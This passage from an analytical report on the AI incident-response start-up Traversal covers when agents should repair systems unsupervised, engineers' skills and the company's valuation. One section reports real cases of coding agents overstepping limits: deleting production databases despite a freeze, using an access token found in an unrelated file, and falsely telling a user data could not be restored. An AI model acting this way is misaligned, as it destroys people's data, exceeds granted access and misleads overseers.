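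These examples assume that a correct diagnosis always leads to a correct fix, which the R2Act results contradict. Google's evaluations are rightly strict, counting a repair as correct only if it matches the right action in every detail, including the program and version to undo, so a vague suggestion to "rollback" fails.

The required accuracy also depends on how much damage a wrong fix does:

| What happens if the fix is wrong | Average cost | Accuracy needed |
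|---|---|---|
| Engineers undo it, losing 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 25% |
| It costs an hour | 60 minutes | 67% |
| It usually costs an hour, but 1 time in 100 it costs 100 hours | 119 minutes | 80% |
| It usually costs an hour, but 1 time in 100 it costs 1,000 hours | 659 minutes | 96% |

Reversible fixes therefore need much less accuracy, while a rare disaster can outweigh all the ordinary mistakes. Rare disasters are also hard to measure. If 1 wrong fix in 100 destroys data, an agent has about a 60 percent chance of making 50 wrong fixes without destroying any, and its owners might conclude that it is safe. Denying the agent permission to delete data is better than estimating how often it will do so.

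A fix that is easy to reverse at first can become harder to reverse later. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when dozens of changes follow a faulty one, going back to the last good version may also remove security patches and other repairs. They recommend using feature flags to turn off only the faulty part.

The 30 minutes in the rule also needs adjusting, because removing approval saves only the time spent waiting for it. Khan told webhosting.today (2026) that Copilot saves over 30 minutes per incident on average compared with troubleshooting by hand. Most of that saving comes from faster diagnosis, which customers get even if they have to approve the fix. If the wait is one minute, as at Cloudways, and a wrong fix still loses 60 minutes, the agent must be right more than 98 percent of the time to justify acting alone. If an engineer needs 30 minutes to wake up, log in and read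 the evidence, the required accuracy falls back to two-thirds. An agent that asks for approval in the afternoon might therefore reasonably act alone at night.

All of this assumes that the person who approves fixes would reject every wrong one, which is too optimistic. An engineer who has just woken up may approve whatever the screen recommends. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect that a fourfold increase in code would likewise lead to fatigue and rubber-stamping in code review. If the approver catches only half of the wrong fixes, the bar in the original example falls from 67 percent to 50. If the approver catches none, approval delays fixes without stopping any of the wrong ones.

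Delay also harms customers. The retailer was losing 20 payments a minute, so if an agent had found the cause and then waited 20 minutes for an engineer, another 400 payments would have failed. Advice alone may have limited value. In a controlled comparison at Google, giving on-call engineers a likely cause and suggested next steps cut the average time to contain an incident by a modest 10 percent. Acting immediately on a correct diagnosis might save more time.

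Google grants permission for one kind of action at a time. AI Operator needs a person's approval for critical operations but can act alone in minor incidents. A separate program first simulates each action and checks that it addresses an open incident and doesn't clash with other work in progress. If the risk is unusually high, this program sends the request to an engineer. For example, moving traffic away from a group of servers may be safe on most days but dangerous at peak hours. Engineers can also pause every agent with a "Red Button". This design follows the decision rule well, but Google's paper gives no error rate for the repairs that AI Operator makes alone.

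### What permissions did agents have when they did damage?

AI agents have already damaged live systems. The people or companies involved confirmed the damage in four cases from 2025 and 2026, though Amazon disputes that AI was to blame in one.

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent and had declared a freeze on all changes, according to Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still write to the production database while doing development work. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development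 databases from production ones.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage after choosing to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended, according to The Verge's report in AI Incident Database's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026). Amazon confirmed a brief interruption, in one of its 39 regions, to a service that shows customers their cloud costs. It blamed the permissions and said that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. That is true, but it is also a good reason to limit what agents can access. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production.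 It denies the Financial Times's report of another outage.

The engineer Alexey Grigorev temporarily lost a website because he let Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, both plan and carry out changes. A setup mistake on his new laptop made the live system look like duplicates that were safe to delete. Nolan (2026) reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that the agent deleted the network, the services and a database with years of course material. Amazon support helped him restore the data. Claude Code can be set to ask before taking certain actions, but Grigorev said he had removed the safety checks by relying on the agent too much.

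In the fastest loss, in April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, in nine seconds. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that Cursor was doing routine work when it ran into a login problem on a test system, found an access token (a password for programs) in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the database. The hosting company, Railway, confirmed in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the customer's entire account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. People who deleted data on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but programs did not. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48 hours to programs. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's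 database* reports that PocketOS's founder blamed such weaknesses in the surrounding systems more than the model.

In each case, the agent could change far more than its task required. Better instructions might have helped, but narrower permissions would have prevented the damage even if the agent had ignored every instruction. Nobody can step in within nine seconds, so the limits have to be in place beforehand. Google gives agents their own identities, separate from their developers', and grants access only when a task needs it. Companies can also keep backups where an agent's account can't delete them.

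None of these four cases involved Traversal, but they matter to its customers because its repair loop hands the fix to a coding agent, and Traversal's read-only access doesn't restrict what that agent can do. It is hard to say how common such damage is. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells data security products, and calculating a rate would also require knowing how many agents did no harm. Telemetry can also contain text written by outsiders, which is another reason to limit what an agent that reads it can change.

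### Will engineers still know how to step in?

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which dealt mainly with industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which are often the hardest. Operators must also take over when the machine fails, but they get less practice because it usually works. Until then, they have to watch for rare faults, which people do badly. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need help, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

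Suppose ten on-call engineers share 100 incidents a year, and an agent takes over the easiest 90. Each engineer then handles one incident a year instead of ten, and it is harder than most of those ten were. The engineer must also judge whether the agent's diagnosis is wrong, with little recent practice at diagnosing incidents.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the growth of software, and want engineers to design the limits on agents instead. This is reasonable for routine repairs. But when AI Operator can't find a cause, it passes the incident to a person, who presumably needs manual skills more than ever. Google tests its agents against answers that human experts have verified, and builds examples for them from the steps engineers took in real incidents. If agents handle nearly every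 incident, there will be fewer new examples for them to learn from and fewer experts to check the answers.

Recent evidence from working engineers is mixed and mostly anecdotal. One Amazon engineer told Fortune that people rely on AI so heavily that they stop reviewing code at all, while some of Khan's customers insist on checking Copilot's fixes themselves. None of the sources cited here tested whether engineers become worse at diagnosis after working with an agent. A company could test this by regularly timing its engineers as they investigate past incidents without seeing the agent's answer. The exercise would also give them the practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed.

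## What would justify a $1 billion valuation?

Customers mostly pay Traversal for diagnosis and advice today, but the company aims to build production systems that repair themselves. The $1 billion valuation covers both the present business and the chance that it becomes a larger business built on self-repairing systems. Traversal hasn't disclosed its revenue, so outsiders can't say how much of the valuation is for each. Its growth claims, usage figures and the prices investors have paid for similar companies narrow the possibilities.

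### What the price means

Neither TrustList nor MoveTheNeedle.news says whether the $1 billion includes the new $120 million. Start-ups usually quote their valuation after the investment, so the investors probably valued the company at $880 million before the round and bought 12 percent of it. If the $1 billion excludes the new money, they bought 10.7 percent. The difference is too small to affect the arithmetic below.

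The headline valuation also prices every share as if they were the same, so it isn't what somebody would pay for the whole company. Investors in a round like this usually receive preferred shares, which are worth more than employees' shares because they let investors take their money back before founders and employees get anything. Traversal hasn't published its terms. If they are standard and the company later sells for $300 million, the Series B investors could take $120 million instead of the $36 million that a 12 percent share of the sale would give them.

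### How much revenue would it take?

Investors often judge a software company by its multiple, which is its valuation divided by its annual recurring revenue. Traversal's revenue is private, so the revenue figures below are invented.

| ARR (illustration only) | Value at 100 times ARR | Value at 50 times ARR | Value at 20 times ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 billion | $500 million | $200 million |
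| $20 million | $2 billion | $1 billion | $400 million |
| $50 million | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |

A multiple of 50 looks absurd for a slow-growing company, since it would take 50 years of revenue, before any costs, to equal the purchase price. But the multiple can fall quickly if the company grows fast. If Traversal has $20 million of ARR and grows ninefold again, $1 billion will be less than six times its revenue. If its ARR only doubles, the multiple will still be 25. The valuation therefore depends much more on next year's growth than on this year's revenue.

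### Ninefold since when?

Traversal claims that its ARR has risen ninefold, but reports of the claim differ on the period. Dina gives it as since the start of the year, and Mullick as the six months before the announcement.

An earlier press release helps to choose between them. When Traversal made its Incident Workers generally available, it said that its ARR had grown eightfold over the past six months. The release mentions a test version that came out on 30 June, so those six months all fell in 2026. If ARR grew eightfold in that time but only ninefold in the whole year to November, it grew just 12.5 percent in the other months combined (9 ÷ 8 = 1.125). That would be an abrupt stall, yet customers' use of the product roughly doubled between the two announcements.

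If ARR instead rose ninefold in the six months to November, both claims fit steady growth of a little over 40 percent a month, which makes Mullick's version more likely. But at that pace ARR would have grown about 36-fold since January, and it would be odd for Traversal to advertise the smaller number.

On either reading, the growth started from a small base. A company that reaches $20 million after growing ninefold had $2.2 million before, which two or three large contracts could supply. A few customers could also account for most of the increase. PepsiCo planned to go from four applications to 66, so if it pays by the application, its bill would rise more than sixteenfold. Dina links the growth to customers such as PepsiCo and Nubank widening their use. This is a good sign, because companies seldom expand a product that has failed in a pilot. It also means that losing one customer could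 hurt. If five customers supply half of the revenue in equal parts, losing one would cut revenue by a tenth.

ARR can also include contracts from customers who have little experience with the product, because companies commonly count a contract at its full yearly value once it is signed. Nubank's chief executive called his bank's rollout "early" after five weeks, but its contract may already count in full. First renewals will be better evidence, but most of Traversal's customers have not been with it long enough for many to have happened.

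### What counts as an investigation?

Traversal gives more detail about usage than about revenue. It says monthly investigations rose this year from 513 to nearly 73,000, a 142-fold increase, according to TrustList. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that the company also claims more than 150,000 investigations in the last quarter, for over 4,000 engineers. The two figures are compatible, since monthly totals of 30,000, 47,000 and 73,000, for example, would add up to 150,000.

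Most of the 142-fold increase comes from starting the count in January, when customers ran 513 investigations. Traversal had barely started selling then, and it didn't formally introduce its product until March. By the time of the earlier press release, customers were running 71,400 investigations a quarter, or 23,800 a month, already 46 times the January figure. Between that quarter and the latest one, investigations grew 2.1-fold and the number of engineers grew 1.6-fold, from 2,500 to 4,000. This later growth is still very fast, and it is a better guide to the future.

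MoveTheNeedle.news points out that Traversal's count of investigations includes general questions about a company's systems as well as incidents, so an investigation can be much smaller than the word suggests. Traversal broke down the earlier quarter's work into 1,000 major incidents, 15,000 minor ones and 5,000 changes to production, a total of 21,000 events for 71,400 investigations. If each event took one investigation, about 70 percent of the investigations were for something else, though engineers may have investigated some events several times.

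More than half of the activity came from uses that Traversal says it never designed the product for, such as finding ways to cut costs or checking that the customer's official inventory of its systems is correct. The map of a customer's systems may therefore be valuable for many jobs, which would let Traversal sell to more people than the on-call team. But a cheap general-purpose chatbot is at its best on questions like "which team owns this service?", and Traversal's expensive causal search adds little to the answers.

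One customer could account for a large part of the 150,000 investigations. The Cloudways Copilot runs over 1,000 a day, or about 91,000 a quarter, and many of them start automatically. If Traversal includes them, they make up about 60 percent of the total. The faults Copilot handles are full disks and floods of bot traffic on small websites.

The usage figures do give a rough check on the invented revenues. At the latest quarter's rate, customers run 600,000 investigations a year.

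| ARR (illustration only) | Revenue per investigation | Revenue per engineer per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $17 | $2,500 |
| $20 million | $33 | $5,000 |
| $50 million | $83 | $12,500 |

Large companies pay $5,000 a year for an engineer's tools, especially when the product also watches alerts that nobody reads. But $12,500 would be a lot for a product that many of these engineers use about three times a week. An ARR of $10 million to $20 million therefore looks more plausible than $50 million, and it implies that investors paid between 50 and 100 times revenue. A single bank that pays several million dollars for company-wide access, regardless of how many engineers log in, would make this estimate wrong.

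### Customers who share Traversal's investors

Several of Traversal's best-known customers have financial ties to the company or its backers.

- American Express is a customer, and its investment arm, Amex Ventures, owns shares in Traversal. In a release about new executives, Traversal described the investment as part of a larger relationship between the two companies.
- Nubank is a customer, and Redpoint Ventures, which co-led the Series B, names it among its own investments in the company description at the end of a Traversal press release. Sequoia was also an early backer of Nubank.
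- Harvey is a customer, and has raised money from both Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins.

Traversal named five customers when it announced the round, and these are three of them. The other two are PepsiCo and DigitalOcean.

None of this is improper or unusual. Venture firms introduce the companies they invest in to one another, and a bank that likes a product may well want shares in its maker. But a sale through a shared investor is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a company with no such connection. Harvey or Nubank may have agreed to a trial that another company would have refused, and Traversal can't count on investor introductions for its next hundred customers.

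Traversal's publicity makes the ties easy to overlook. In the earlier press release, Agarwal said that "a customer" had called its first experience of the product the "Claude Code moment for SRE". A Traversal blog post, *Site Reliability Engineering (SRE) Is Having Its Claude Code Moment*, attributes almost the same words to an engineer at American Express. The engineer may have been sincere, and according to Traversal made the remark to a colleague unprompted. But the customer was probably also a shareholder, and Traversal should have disclosed that in the press release.

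The investors' decisions are better evidence for the price. Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia have seen the company's accounts since 2025, and both invested again. Existing shareholders benefit when a new round raises the value of their shares, but Khosla Ventures and Redpoint were new investors with no earlier shares to mark up. They have presumably seen the revenue figure, which outsiders have to guess.

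### Who else sells this?

Beckett (2026), an engineer writing on his own site, compares the options for a company that has good monitoring but no AI team. It can buy from an established vendor such as Datadog, Dynatrace or PagerDuty, or from a specialist start-up such as Cleric, Resolve AI or Traversal. He thinks the established vendors often make economic sense, but warns that they train on the customer's operational data. The start-ups can work without taking in all of the data, but the customer has to rely on a smaller company that may not last, a risk that Traversal's $120 million round partly addresses.

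| Rival | What it sells | Its advantage over Traversal |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve AI | An independent AI SRE | None by design, since it is the most direct rival |
| Datadog | Bits AI SRE, an agent inside its monitoring product | It already stores the data |
| PagerDuty | An SRE Agent inside its incident-response product | It already calls the engineer |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Agents for their own clouds | They run the servers |
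| Antimetal | Agents that read compressed telemetry | Openness about what its compression loses |
| Robusta | HolmesGPT, an open-source investigation agent | Anyone can use the code for free |

Resolve AI announced a $1 billion valuation before Traversal did. Freshworks, which sells customer-service and IT software, bought Robusta, according to a headline on TrustList. Larger software companies that want their own agent can evidently buy one, so Traversal's investors might also get their money back through a sale, but its customers could buy a competing agent from one of those larger companies.

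The established vendors' main strength is that customers already use their products. Since July 2026, customers of PagerDuty Advance, PagerDuty's package of AI features, have been able to set the company's agent to start work automatically when an incident opens (PagerDuty, *Trigger SRE Agent from Incident Workflows now Generally Available*, 2026). They can do this without a new supplier, security review or separate contract. Datadog also has a technical advantage, because Traversal's agents must stay within the limits Datadog sets on outside requests, while Datadog's own agent doesn't have to.

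Traversal's best reply, which its founders made in the podcast with Sequoia Capital, is that monitoring companies earn their money by storing data, which leaves an opening for a company that charges for answers. An engineer at one Traversal customer used the product to look for redundant logging and found more than $1 million a year in possible savings on monitoring tools. A company that charges by the gigabyte has little reason to build that feature. Large companies also tend to use several monitoring tools at once, and Datadog has no particular incentive to make its agent good at reading Splunk data.

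This argument doesn't apply to Resolve AI, which is equally independent. Traversal needs a more accurate product or a lower price to compete with such rivals, but buyers can't easily compare accuracy or price. Traversal has published no benchmark score, and the menu on its website lists no prices.

### Could a company build its own?

General coding agents did better than purpose-built diagnostic agents in the independent tests by Bi and colleagues, and any company can connect a coding agent to its own tools. Traversal's *Why You Can't Build an AI SRE with Claude Code* predicts that a company that builds its own agent this way will spend 18 months and $5 million on senior engineers, and will end up with something that works in demonstrations but not in a serious incident. It also predicts that the agent will run into request limits, lose track of long investigations and sound confident when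 it is wrong, and that the engineer the company can least spare will have to update it every time the systems change.

Some of these objections are strong. Traversal estimates that engineers need about 100 hours per application to write down its procedures and dependencies. For PepsiCo's 3,000 applications, that would be 300,000 hours, or a year's work for 150 people. Monitoring systems also limit requests, and an agent that queries one too heavily could slow it down during an outage.

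The cost estimate is much weaker. Traversal assumes a million alerts a day at $5 for each AI investigation, which comes to $5 million a day. But its own fact sheet puts the number for large enterprises at just over 15,000. Changing the assumptions changes the answer enormously:

| What the company investigates | Cost of each investigation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 alerts a day (Traversal's example) | $5 | $1.8 billion |
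| 15,000 alerts a day | $5 | $27 million |
| 15,000 alerts a day | $0.26 | $1.4 million |
| 100 high-priority alerts a day | $5 | $183,000 |

Codex cost 26 cents per case in Bi and colleagues' test, but the systems there were small, so a bank would probably pay more. Traversal used the figure of 100 alerts a day for PepsiCo, though no sensible company would fully investigate every alert.

Monaco's *Build or Buy?* describes how the software start-up built its own AI SRE agent after trying a couple of commercial products, which it doesn't name. Its engineers found the products wrong so often that trusting them did more harm than good. The products also needed elaborate written procedures, and at times their makers recommended giving them direct access to Monaco's database. Monaco then built a Slack bot called HAL from open-source software and models it rents from Amazon. One engineer got it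 running in less than two weeks. HAL has read-only access to Monaco's documents, database and Datadog account, and can open tickets and propose small code changes. Monaco puts the cost at a quarter to a third of what the vendors charge.

Two weeks of one engineer's time is about 80 hours, close to Traversal's estimate of 100 for each application. But Monaco has one main product, while a bank has thousands of applications. Monaco reports that HAL sometimes drops replies or makes things up, and that its engineers have no set of test cases for checking whether a change has improved it. Monaco writes that the experience gave it some sympathy for the vendors, and that it may hand the job to one later.

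HAL, a bot that one start-up built for itself, starts 800 to 1,000 runs a week, or roughly 12,000 a quarter. That is about 8 percent of the number of investigations Traversal reports for all its customers. Many of HAL's runs answer product questions, but so do many of Traversal's investigations. The comparison suggests that a high count is easy to reach once people can ask a bot for help in Slack.

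Wild Moose (2026), a rival vendor, says Microsoft's team struggled with agents that passed requests back and forth endlessly and with monitoring data too large to give a model directly. The team's solution was to save the data to files and let the model write programs to analyse them. So even a company with Microsoft's resources found the job hard, as Traversal would expect. But the solution is a general technique that the simple agents in Bi and colleagues' test also used, and other companies can copy it without repeating Microsoft's mistakes.

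Building an agent in-house is therefore realistic for small companies with good engineers, but much less so for a big bank. Traversal has more or less conceded the smaller companies. It says in its fact sheet that companies with simpler systems may not get the product's full value, and it describes its typical customer as a Fortune 500 company. This makes its claim about home-made agents more believable but leaves it with few possible customers.

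### Serval, Temporal and Dash0

Other funding rounds from about the same time show what investors would pay for related businesses. The last column assumes that each valuation includes the money raised in that round.

| Company and round | Raised | Valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traversal, November 2026 | $120 million | $1 billion | 12% |
| Dash0, Series B | $110 million | $1 billion | 11% |
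| Serval, December 2025 | $75 million | $1 billion | 7.5% |
| Serval, October 2026 | $150 million | $3 billion | 5% |
| Temporal, September 2026 | $550 million | $12.55 billion | 4.4% |

Dash0 is the closest match. It sells an observability product, so it collects the kind of data that Traversal only reads. The figures come from a banner above Dash0's *Inside the AI SRE Boom* (2025), a podcast episode in which Dash0's Mirko Novakovic interviewed Agarwal. The two companies got nearly identical terms from investors, which suggests that Traversal's price was normal for its field. The similarity doesn't show that the field's prices are sensible, since the same few firms set many of them.

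Serval sells agents that handle employees' IT requests, such as access to a program or help with a laptop. Serval (2025) said that revenue had grown 500 percent in the three months after its previous round, and that customers had started using the product in human resources, legal and finance departments. Sequoia led that round and Redpoint took part. Ten months later Serval's valuation had tripled, as Riley (2026) reported in *Serval raises $150M at $3B valuation*. But Serval's product is easier to sell than Traversal's. Every company has IT requests, most are simple, and a mistake affects one person. Traversal has to prove that its product works on rare and difficult failures at companies with thousands of services.

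Deutscher (2026), in *Software reliability specialist Temporal valued at $12.55B in $550M round*, puts Temporal in the reliability business too, but its product does a different job. Developers build their programs on Temporal's software, which records each step so that a process can continue after a crash. If the retailer's server failed just after charging a shopper's card, the program would resume by recording the order, without charging the card again. Temporal can charge for every process that runs, whether or not anything breaks, and a customer that wanted to leave would have to rewrite its programs. Traversal only reads existing data, so a customer can install it quickly and could remove it in an afternoon, losing only the map and the staff knowledge stored with it. That knowledge grows with every incident and may be Traversal's best protection against rivals.

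AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, two days after Traversal announced its round. The fall didn't change Traversal's valuation, because investors had already agreed on the price and a private company gets a new one only when it sells new shares. It could affect the next round, though. If the multiples that investors pay for fast-growing software fell by a quarter, Traversal would need a third more revenue to be worth the same $1 billion. It would add that much in about a month if ARR kept growing at 40 percent a month, or in about ten months if growth had slowed to 40 percent a year. With $120 million in new cash, Traversal can choose when to raise more, which rivals that planned to raise money this winter may not be able to do.

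### Is there a $32 billion market?

Kleiner Perkins' *Traversal* calls observability one of the largest markets in technology and points to the successful public companies it has produced. In its release about joining Redpoint's InfraRed 100, a list of promising infrastructure companies, Traversal cites a $32 billion market and a forecast by the research firm Gartner of 85 percent adoption by 2029. Both numbers are second-hand, and neither is a forecast of Traversal's sales.

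If the $32 billion came entirely from the Global 2000, each company would have to spend an average of $16 million a year. That might be believable for all monitoring, but Traversal's customers still pay for Datadog or Splunk. Its market is what they will spend on top of that, plus whatever they can save on storage and engineers' time.

Adoption is an even weaker guide to revenue, because a company that switches on the agent in its existing PagerDuty package counts as an adopter. If 85 percent of the Global 2000, or 1,700 companies, used an AI SRE by 2029, and Traversal won a tenth of them at $1 million a year each, it would have 170 customers and $170 million of ARR. At ten times revenue, a more usual multiple for an established software company, it would be worth $1.7 billion.

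That would be a fine business but a mediocre investment. Venture investors take the risk of losing everything, so suppose the Series B investors want three times their money in five years, or $360 million. Later rounds will dilute them, and if their 12 percent shrinks to 9.6 percent, the company must be worth $3.75 billion. At ten times revenue, that means $375 million of ARR. The growth this requires depends on where Traversal starts:

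| ARR today (illustration only) | Growth needed to reach $375 million | Average per year for five years |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 37.5-fold | 106% |
| $20 million | 18.75-fold | 80% |
| $50 million | 7.5-fold | 50% |

All three are slower than Traversal's growth this year, though very few software companies have kept up 80 percent for five years.

With 170 customers, $375 million is $2.2 million each. Labour savings alone would not support that, since PepsiCo's claimed 6,000 hours a year are worth $600,000 at $100 an hour, and no customer would pay Traversal everything it saves. Shorter outages could, because downtime costs $15,000 a minute by Splunk's figure, or $2.2 million for about two and a half hours. If a customer paid a quarter of what it saved, Traversal would have to prevent about ten hours of downtime a year, or 3 percent of the 333 hours that Splunk's figures imply for the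 average company.

Ten hours is a modest goal by Splunk's broad definition of downtime, but it is 13 percent of the 77 hours of serious outages that New Relic reports. In the only published estimate from a customer, Eventbrite expected to save $740,000 a year from less downtime, a quarter of which is $185,000. Eventbrite is far smaller than American Express, so its bill should be smaller too. For a quarter of its savings to reach $2.2 million, the typical customer would have to save about twelve times as much as Eventbrite expected to.
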